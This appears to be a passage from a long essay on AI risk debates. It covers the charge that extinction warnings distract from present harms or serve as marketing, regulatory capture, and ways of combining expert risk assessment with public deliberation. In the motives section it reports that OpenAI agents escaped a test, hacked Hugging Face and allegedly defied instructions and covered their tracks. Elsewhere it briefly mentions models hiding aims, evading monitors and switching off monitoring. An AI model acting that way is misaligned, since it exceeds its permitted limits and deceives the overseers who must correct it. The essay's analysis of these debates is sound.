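
Swoboda and colleagues also note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it neglected the dangers of smaller models. California has since passed a law on the most advanced models, so its legislators have acted on both present harms and catastrophic risk.

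The best recent example for the distraction charge comes from a writer who takes catastrophic risk seriously. In the September essay *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has shifted from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Phillips mentions this to show that independent bodies are worried, but it is also just what the distraction charge predicts. The shift may have other causes, and cyberattacks are a present harm too, so one agency can't settle the matter. In Washington, the warnings of September 2026 had little immediate effect on legislation of any kind. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

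Even clear evidence that money had moved from present harms to extinction risk wouldn't show that the move was a mistake. To call extinction a distraction, a critic has to think that the danger is small or that little can be done about it. Richards and colleagues argue that it is small, because a superintelligent AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, and people would have many chances to intervene before that changed. Grunewald concluded that both sides would do better to argue about the size of the risks, because agreement on that would settle most of the dispute about distraction.

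### Is doom a sales pitch?

Seymour (2026) uses the term "criti-hype" to explain why a company would advertise a product by saying that it might kill its customers. His essay, *The extinction pitch*, first appeared in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Anyone who believes that a machine could end humanity also believes that it is enormously powerful, and investors put money into powerful technology. Seymour doesn't think Coxon and Hubinger are lying, but he claims that their warnings help the industry.

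Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, likewise sets aside what the executives believe. She finds their timing suspicious because they spoke up just as Americans of all political views were turning against data centres and New York was restricting AI in its classrooms. Another explanation for the timing is that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Phillips says that such events prompted Coxon to resign. The opposition Lennard describes also arose after three years of prominent extinction warnings, so the warnings can't have distracted people very much.

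It is unclear whether such warnings make money. Seymour notes that they haven't hurt valuations, and that Anthropic is worth about $965 billion. But Anthropic also sells software that many businesses want, and its valuation doesn't show how much of it comes from fear. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings, though a few days of falling prices can have many causes. The warnings don't seem to have gained the executives much support in government. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see them as a "monumental political liability".

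Anthropic's behaviour fits both a cynical and an honest explanation. Its official report rated the risk from its current models as low while one of its own researchers was warning of extinction within a decade. A cynic would expect this, since a company wants customers to think its current products are safe and investors to think its future ones will be extremely powerful. An honest company that expected its models to become much more dangerous would make the same two statements.

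Exaggerating AI's abilities can also do harm now. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggeration has encouraged armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready, and has made people more likely to trust it when it is wrong. This is a good reason to describe AI accurately, but understating its abilities can do harm too. Blix and Glimmer, who are fierce critics of the industry, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling AI a con or its doomsayers advertisers is "dangerously inadequate". They point to visas that the authorities revoked after AI tools flagged what people had said. A union that believed AI was useless would be badly prepared if an employer replaced its members with it.

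### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive affects how strongly a warning counts as evidence of danger. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 50, or 5%, are dangerous. An independent scientist warns about 40 of the dangerous ones and mistakenly warns about 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A technology she warns about therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%. A company that profits from sounding powerful warns about 45 of the dangerous technologies and 570 of the harmless ones, so its warning raises the chance only to about 7%. If it warned about all 1,000, the chance would stay at 5% and its warnings would be no evidence of danger.

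If a company would have issued the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning is not evidence either way. Someone who had reason to put the chance of danger at 5% before hearing it should still put it at 5%. They should go lower only if they think the company is more likely to warn about harmless products than about dangerous ones.

Motive matters less when other people can check the evidence. Seymour and Phillips disagree about OpenAI's escaped agents. Seymour says that the models "did what they were instructed to do", since OpenAI had relaxed their safeguards to test their hacking skills. Phillips says that they defied explicit instructions to stay off the internet and tried to cover their tracks. Anyone with access to the logs and instructions can settle most of this, whoever profits from the story. The public also didn't have to take OpenAI's word that a break-in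 had happened, because Hugging Face reported it first.

Testimony is also more credible when the speaker gives something up to offer it. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". If it was, it would lose most of its value as evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are harder to dismiss, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

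The science writer Philip Ball complains in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists assume the people who make a technology know best where it will lead. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the right reply to its warnings should address "the framing" rather than the probabilities. He is right that skill at building neural networks doesn't make someone a good forecaster of wars, laws and markets. But better framing can't replace an estimate of the danger. A government deciding whether to pay for protection needs to know roughly how likely the disaster is, even if it has to ask someone other than Hubinger.

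### Who says so with nothing to sell?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about the idea that AI might destroy humanity years before companies sold chatbots, and Seymour himself notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. The wish to sell chatbots therefore can't explain where the idea came from. It might explain why the idea has spread so far, since companies and rich donors have paid for much of the research. In a 2023 Scientific American essay, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI hype, complained that too many papers on AI come from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry money.

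Phillips lists people outside the companies who have called for stronger precautions, including independent academics and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. But the list supports several different claims. Bailey, for example, warned about risks to the banking system, not human extinction. Phillips accepts this, and argues only that advanced AI could be much more dangerous than those who talk of criti-hype admit.

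The most independent estimates of extinction risk are probably those of the superforecasters, who built their reputations on other subjects. Their median of 0.38% by 2100 is far below Hubinger's figure, and they badly underestimated AI's progress, but even 0.38% would be an alarming risk for anyone to impose on eight billion people. The argument from motive therefore gives some reason to doubt the companies' highest estimates, but it doesn't justify treating the danger as a marketing invention.

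### If they believe it, why are they building it?

A different criticism takes the companies at their word. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, states its argument in its title. The argument works whether or not the warnings are true, because executives are knowingly risking everyone's lives if they believe the warnings and deceiving the public if they don't.

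The companies usually answer that if careful people don't build the technology, careless people will. This could be right. Suppose a race among careless companies carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A careful company joins, with a 30% chance of winning and of cutting the risk to 5% if it does. The overall risk falls to 8.5%. But if its arrival makes the others hurry, so that the risk when one of them wins goes up to 13%, the overall risk becomes 10.6%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. To know whether joining would reduce the risk, its founders would need good evidence about their effect on rivals, and they have a strong motive to judge themselves favorably.

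The criticism is a strong one of the companies' conduct, but it isn't evidence about the risk. A doctor who smokes may be a hypocrite, but that doesn't change the fact that cigarettes cause cancer. An executive may also sincerely want every company to stop but refuse to stop alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Asking a government to restrain every company is consistent with that position, but it makes people suspect that the executive wants to write the rules.

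### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks made this charge against Amodei's proposed law, which would require outside tests and a waiting period and let the government block training. VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe the dispute in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a column that treats the companies' pleas for limits as an admission that they don't trust themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the column and adds that perhaps the companies just want to "block new competitors".

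Parts of the plan could favor large companies over newcomers. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a newcomer with revenue of $100 million would spend half of its revenue. Exempting companies whose models are well behind the leaders' would spare most newcomers, but not one that was about to catch up.

The waiting period, by contrast, would most hinder the companies that build models fastest, and so whichever company had gone furthest in using AI to build AI. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so this would be a strange rule for it to choose if it only wanted to protect its lead. The government's power to block training could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who held that power.

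Even a law that favoured Anthropic could be a response to a real danger. Large drug companies can afford clinical trials more easily than small ones, and patients still need the trials. The remedy for capture is to have people outside the companies write and enforce the rules. Noah (2026) takes this view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the regulation, but he also thinks Trump is foolish to say that none is needed.

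### Those who gain from calm

Companies have more often profited by denying danger than by exaggerating it. Swoboda and colleagues mention the tobacco and energy industries, which typically played down the risks of their products. AI may be an exception, because warnings that it is dangerously powerful could also attract buyers, whereas the deadliness of cigarettes doesn't help sell them. Still, many people in the AI industry would gain if the public stopped worrying.

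Sacks is a venture capitalist. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says he has extensive investments in AI and has steered government policy to benefit the industry. The project is a watchdog group that lists him as a villain, so its account needs checking too. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI, when he urged people to concentrate on current problems and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the essay on finite attention that he co-wrote argues against regulating AI as strictly as nuclear technology. On the other side, Uuk, who co-wrote the reply to the distraction charge, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI.

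None of these interests makes anyone's argument wrong. Richards and colleagues' point about limited legislative time doesn't depend on who makes it, and readers can check Swoboda and colleagues' Californian examples. Interests matter more when someone asks to be trusted. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks called the alarm "a panic" and left safety to the developers. That is hard to reconcile with his charge against Amodei. If AI companies are self-interested enough to invent a danger to hobble their rivals, they are poor candidates to police themselves. Sacks could answer that competition will punish a company whose products hurt its customers. It does so for ordinary faults, but it can't punish a company for a mistake that kills everyone.

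## How can technical and normative analysis be combined?

People who study AI's present harms and people who worry about losing control of AI often argue in public but seldom write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They found 6,442 papers at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety (topics such as robustness, deception and loss of control) or AI ethics (topics such as bias, privacy and accountability). They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, and that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two.

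If this is right, the people who can test whether a model evades its monitor rarely work with those who ask whom the monitor should protect. The two fields are probably separate, but the figures make the gap look wider than the evidence shows.

### How far apart are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers and two lists of keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. The keywords matched many irrelevant papers, so a language model checked every match and discarded nearly half. They scored each remaining paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as "mixed". About 45% of the papers were purely safety, 46% purely ethics and 9.5% mixed.

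The language model only screened papers for relevance, and keywords sorted them into safety or ethics. "Human feedback" is on the safety list and "human-in-the-loop" is on the ethics list, though both can describe people correcting a machine. "AI governance" counts as ethics, so a paper about a treaty on dangerous AI might be classed as ethics.

A bigger problem is that authors were scored in the same way, from all their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people look more alike. Suppose Ann has written one ethics paper and Bob one safety paper, and they write a safety paper together. Ann's average rises from 0 to 0.5, and she no longer counts as purely an ethics researcher. Under this scoring, nobody classed as purely ethics can have written a paper with somebody classed as purely safety. Since the study does find links between the two sides, it must have assigned some mixed authors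 to one side. Mixed authors made up 51% of those with at least two papers, so many of the people behind the 83.1% figure probably work on both subjects.

The claim about 5% of papers is also weaker than it seems. The detailed results give the figure for authors instead, and the best-connected 5% of them lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most academic networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections, whatever the subject. Co-authorship connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. By that measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

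Co-authorship also can't show who reads whose work. And the split between safety and ethics is not the same as the split between technical and normative analysis. Ethics includes technical work, such as measuring how often face-recognition software misidentifies black people, and safety includes moral philosophy, such as arguing about how bad extinction would be. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone make a similar complaint about sorting research by time. They accept that researchers have different priorities, but think "near-term" and "long-term" describe those differences badly.

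Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions and shared tests. One test might require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups of people fairly. Such a test would bring the two fields together, but a new version of the model might resist 99% of attacks instead of 95% and treat one group worse. Someone would have to decide whether that is an improvement, and the researchers would need a procedure for combining their measurements with a judgement about what matters.

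### Experts assess, officials decide

The simplest procedure is to leave the facts to experts and the values to officials, much as Richard Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and let others act on them. Around 1980, the US Congress asked whether the government should separate the two jobs completely, by taking the job of assessing toxic chemicals away from the agencies that regulated them. The National Research Council answered in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators came to call the Red Book.

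*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, recommended that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. But it rejected moving assessors to a separate organisation, because they would be slower to give regulators what they needed and the move would not produce any new knowledge about chemicals.

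The committee also recognised that assessment involves choices that evidence can't settle. Suppose a large dose of a chemical gives cancer to an extra 10% of rats, and people receive a thousandth of that dose. If risk falls in proportion to dose, the chemical will cause about 100 extra cancers among a million people. If small doses are harmless, it will cause none. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted the government to settle them in advance by writing "inference guidelines", rules that every agency would follow unless there was scientific evidence for an exception. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explains that without a rule, individual assessors would choose case by case, perhaps under pressure from officials who already favoured or opposed regulation. Guidelines still contain value judgements, but officials can't easily adjust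 them to get a particular result.

A regulator could write similar rules for AI. For example, if a model's output in more than one run in ten expresses suspicion that it is being tested, assessors might have to treat its good behaviour as no evidence of safety. A company could then not relax the standard after seeing the results. But AI changes much faster than toxicology, so a rule that was sensible for one model might be useless for the next if that model had learned not to express such suspicion.

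In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp propose a separation for research on existential risk. They would divide the field into four:

- *Extinction ethics* asks how bad human extinction would be.
- *Existential ethics* asks which kinds of society would be good or bad, and so which futures would count as existential catastrophes.
- The study of *catastrophic risks* asks what could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is.
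- The study of *extinction risks* asks what could cause human extinction, including the ways in which a lesser catastrophe might lead to it.

Scientists could work on catastrophic and extinction risks without first settling the ethics. An engineer and a demographer could estimate the chance that an AI-designed virus would kill everyone, even if they disagreed about whether extinction would be worse than permanent tyranny.

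Separating technical from normative analysis works less well for tyrannies and other dystopias, since researchers need existential ethics to decide which societies qualify. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories would condemn. They also accept that judging whether a preventive measure is proportionate requires some existential ethics, and that risk analysis "will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden". They think researchers can still make it more objective by defining terms precisely, stating their assumptions openly and separating the two kinds of analysis where possible.

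Toby Ord has proposed doing the two kinds of work one after the other. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people have to know what is worth protecting before they can say what threatens it. Their objection is strongest for measures that close off some futures. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, for example, might protect humanity from one danger while ruling out a future that many people want. The objection has much less force against deflecting an asteroid, which people with almost any view of a good future would support.

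### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most prominent attempt in AI to separate technical from normative analysis. Governments commissioned the series after Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The report summarises the scientific evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks, but it doesn't recommend particular policies.

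The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful, while governments that wait may leave people unprotected. How long to wait depends on which mistake would be worse, and the report leaves that judgment to policymakers. This restraint has made it easier for countries with very different policies to support it.

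But the authors had to decide which risks to include. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, with sections on criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. The first full edition, in January 2025, also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Roytburg and Miller therefore overstated their case when they complained that that edition largely neglected bias and fairness, but their complaint fits the 2026 edition better.

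There are good reasons for a narrower scope. A report on everything would be too long to use, and other bodies study discrimination. New dangers may also be those governments understand least. Still, someone who thinks the state should first stop the harms it already knows about would have chosen a different scope. A minister who uses the report to rank risks by importance can rank only the risks it includes. Deciding which risks deserve a minister's attention is partly a value judgement, and the experts made it when they chose the report's scope.

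### Going back and forth

In 1996 the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, changed its mind about the order of work. *Understanding Risk* argued that analysts and the people affected by a decision should work together from the start. Regulators had concentrated on getting the science right, and the report said they should also get "the right science". It proposed combining deliberation (discussion of what matters and what to do) with analysis (measurement and calculation). People first discuss what they need to know, analysts investigate it, and the results lead to more discussion and sometimes to new questions.

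The planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, shows what can happen when technical and normative analysis are not combined. The government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive material would leak from permanent underground stores, and many experts concluded that the site was potentially acceptable. Most citizens of Nevada remained unconvinced, and there were two objections that better estimates of leakage could not resolve. Some Nevadans asked why their state, which had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear tests, should take everyone else's waste. It also wasn't clear that anyone needed a permanent store yet, because regulators thought surface storage would be safe for decades.

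Another of the Academies' cases, a dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, is closer to AI. Officials planned to settle the dispute by burning some waste and measuring the results, but the test burns made it worse. Some neighbours feared that by the time the results came in, the owners would have spent so much on the plant that the government could no longer refuse it. AI companies also do much of their safety testing after they have paid to train a model. People who helped plan these tests might ask for a decision before training begins, or for a promise that the company will lose its investment if the model fails.

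Deliberation can also change what analysts measure. When California began ranking its environmental risks in 1992, citizens asked for a committee on environmental justice. The committee objected that a ranking by total risk overlooked communities that bore much more than their share. The project then put more emphasis on how risks were distributed, which pleased some participants and dismayed others.

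Imagine that a city wants an AI agent to manage its electricity grid. Engineers plan to measure how often the agent makes mistakes. At the first meeting, a hospital manager asks how long staff would take to regain manual control. The engineers find that it would take six hours, but the hospital's generators last only four. The city could buy more fuel, train more staff or keep the hospital on a separate system. Nobody would have considered these options if the engineers had only reported an error rate.

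This procedure is slow and can be expensive. The National Academies acknowledged legitimate concerns about its practicality and didn't think most decisions needed it. The public has largely trusted experts with the safety of aircraft, for instance, and aircraft have become safer. It is also hard to show that the procedure works. The National Academies admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of their examples, and that there was no clear definition of success. People can spend several years discussing a waste site before it is built, but a company may release several models in that time. Deliberation is therefore better suited to setting standing rules, such as what a company must show before any release, than to judging each new model.

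### Can ordinary people judge AI risk?

Cremer and Kemp want deliberation to include people with no special knowledge, because ordinary people will bear the danger. They propose that policies for reducing existential risk should pass through citizens' assemblies, which they also expect to block extreme ideas. It is hard to imagine a random group of citizens agreeing to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a vast future, even though a philosopher's calculation might favour it.

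Connected by Data, a British campaign group, used a lottery to choose eleven members of the public with varied backgrounds for a panel that met in the week of the 2023 summit. Over several days they attended public events on AI, questioned experts and wrote recommendations together. They asked for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as governments and impartial experts, for training to help workers through the changes AI brings, and for a continuing national conversation about AI.

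A panel of eleven people can't speak for a country, and the government had no duty to respond. The recommendations are also quite general. They cover who should make decisions and who will need help, but not how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable. A panel would need to consider specific options and their downsides before a regulator could base a limit on its answer.

Cremer and Kemp answer the usual objection that lay people can't judge technical claims by arguing that diverse groups often solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and they cite mathematical work in support. That result depends on the members knowing something useful. If eleven people vote on whether a model is hiding its aims, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If the evidence is misleading and each has only a 40% chance, the majority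 will be right about 25% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

A panel is therefore a poor way to detect hidden properties of a model, but a better way to learn how people weigh a year's delay in new medicines against a small chance of disaster, since experts have no special authority on that tradeoff. Juries similarly hear technical evidence from both sides and decide whether a driver took reasonable care.

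But a panel's view of what is acceptable depends on what experts tell it. People who hear that the risk of catastrophe is 0.12% may choose differently from people who hear that it is 20%, and well-informed groups have given both estimates. Whoever picks the expert witnesses could largely determine the result. Critics also say the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where many experts think the danger is small. Organisers can reduce these problems by inviting experts who disagree and asking each to explain which assumptions lead to their estimate.

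### Showing the assumptions

Assessors can do the same on paper. They state the assumptions that evidence doesn't settle, including moral ones, and show how the conclusion changes when each assumption changes. The Red Book committee wanted every written assessment to give the reasons for choosing one assumption over another. Assumptions about small doses, for example, determine whether the same data imply that one form of dioxin is one of the most potent known causes of cancer or much less dangerous. In 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin that drew on about $1 billion of research, and scientists still couldn't agree.

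The next table applies the method to an invented decision about AI. A regulator is deciding whether to delay a powerful model for a year. The delay would postpone treatments that could have saved 200,000 people, but it would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. The regulator's advisers disagree about the size of the reduction and whether future people count. Each cell shows the expected number of lives that the reduction would save, and which choice would save more.

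| Who counts | Delay cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 | Delay cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 800,000: delay | 80,000: release |
| The same people, plus future lives that count for as much as 80 billion more | 8.8 million: delay | 880,000: delay |

The advisers can now see which of their disagreements affect the decision. Those who give this weight to future people would delay the model on either forecast, so they don't need to settle the forecast first. Those who accept the higher estimate don't need to agree on how much weight to give future people. The decision depends on both questions only if the reduction may be as small as 1 in 100,000, so the regulator can see where more research would help.

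The table has four cells because it covers two uncertain assumptions with two possible values each. Ten such assumptions would produce 1,024 cells. No minister will read them all, so the author has to choose which to show, and that choice can mislead readers. Such a table also cannot represent the view that no company may gamble with other people's lives.

Disclosure also works only for assumptions the author has noticed. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's definition of existential risk has one advantage over later ones, because he openly connects a good future with advanced technology, and readers who disagree can reject that connection. A definition in terms of humanity's "potential" sounds more neutral, but researchers may read the same vision of the future into it without realising. An outsider with different values may notice what they have missed, so disclosure is more useful when critics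 help to list the assumptions.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

People who can't agree on values may still agree on a policy. Judges on the same court sometimes support the same verdict for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement". *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies this idea to AI. It suggests that people concerned about present harms and people concerned about distant ones should look for measures both can support and work on them together, while keeping their own views.

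A law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents is a possible example. A civil-rights lawyer might support it to learn about wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors, and a safety researcher to learn about AI agents that switch off their monitoring. They can both support the law without agreeing on which danger is greater or putting a value on future lives.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, give reasons to expect more such overlaps. Policies and research habits adopted now could shape what happens when AI is much more powerful, so anyone worried about the long term should care about present rules. People working on immediate problems can in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans that long-term researchers make. A country that learns to investigate faulty welfare software properly will have trained investigators when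 something worse goes wrong. A tool that shows why a model gave a certain answer could help one person find racial bias and another find a hidden aim.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh show that each group has reasons to take the other's work seriously, but not that their priorities will coincide. Suppose the incident law passes and pays for 100 investigators. The lawyer wants 80 to look into wrongful arrests, and the researcher wants 80 to look into rogue agents. They now have to discuss which harm matters more, and they may find that they also disagree about what counts as a "serious incident". Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements can be brittle, may only be a stopgap, and may settle on principles too vague to be useful. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from 2023 was too vague in this way, since it named a priority but no remedy.

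Researchers on existential risk have tried to accommodate lasting disagreement within their field. In May 2023 a group of them met at a workshop organised by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Eighteen people then signed Futerman and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). The signatories included the philosopher David Thorstad, who disputes the usual calculations about future lives, and Matthijs Maas.

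The signers said they disagreed about methods, evidence, politics and ethics, and even about what existential risk is. They thought the field should welcome this disagreement because the evidence is too thin to justify relying on one approach, and because a wider range of people can form stronger political coalitions. They hoped that when the field needed to act, it would reach incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on all the reasons for it. They also wanted a larger group, rather than a few funders, to decide which research gets support. They admitted that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

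Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in the field discuss their work, were divided. One wanted the signers to name which views deserved more attention and which should stay on the margins. Another suspected that "diversity" meant more left-wing environmentalists and no supporters of Donald Trump. Gideon Futerman, who wrote most of the text, replied that critics had misread it and that the workshop had helped people with opposing views understand each other. A more sympathetic reader worried that the most assertive minority would crowd out quieter ones.

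The statement appears to have changed little. Its signers promised to promote pluralism but set no targets and had no new money to distribute, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 for other reasons. The request for specifics is still a good one, because a general commitment to pluralism doesn't help a funder with thirty applications and money for ten decide which twenty to reject.
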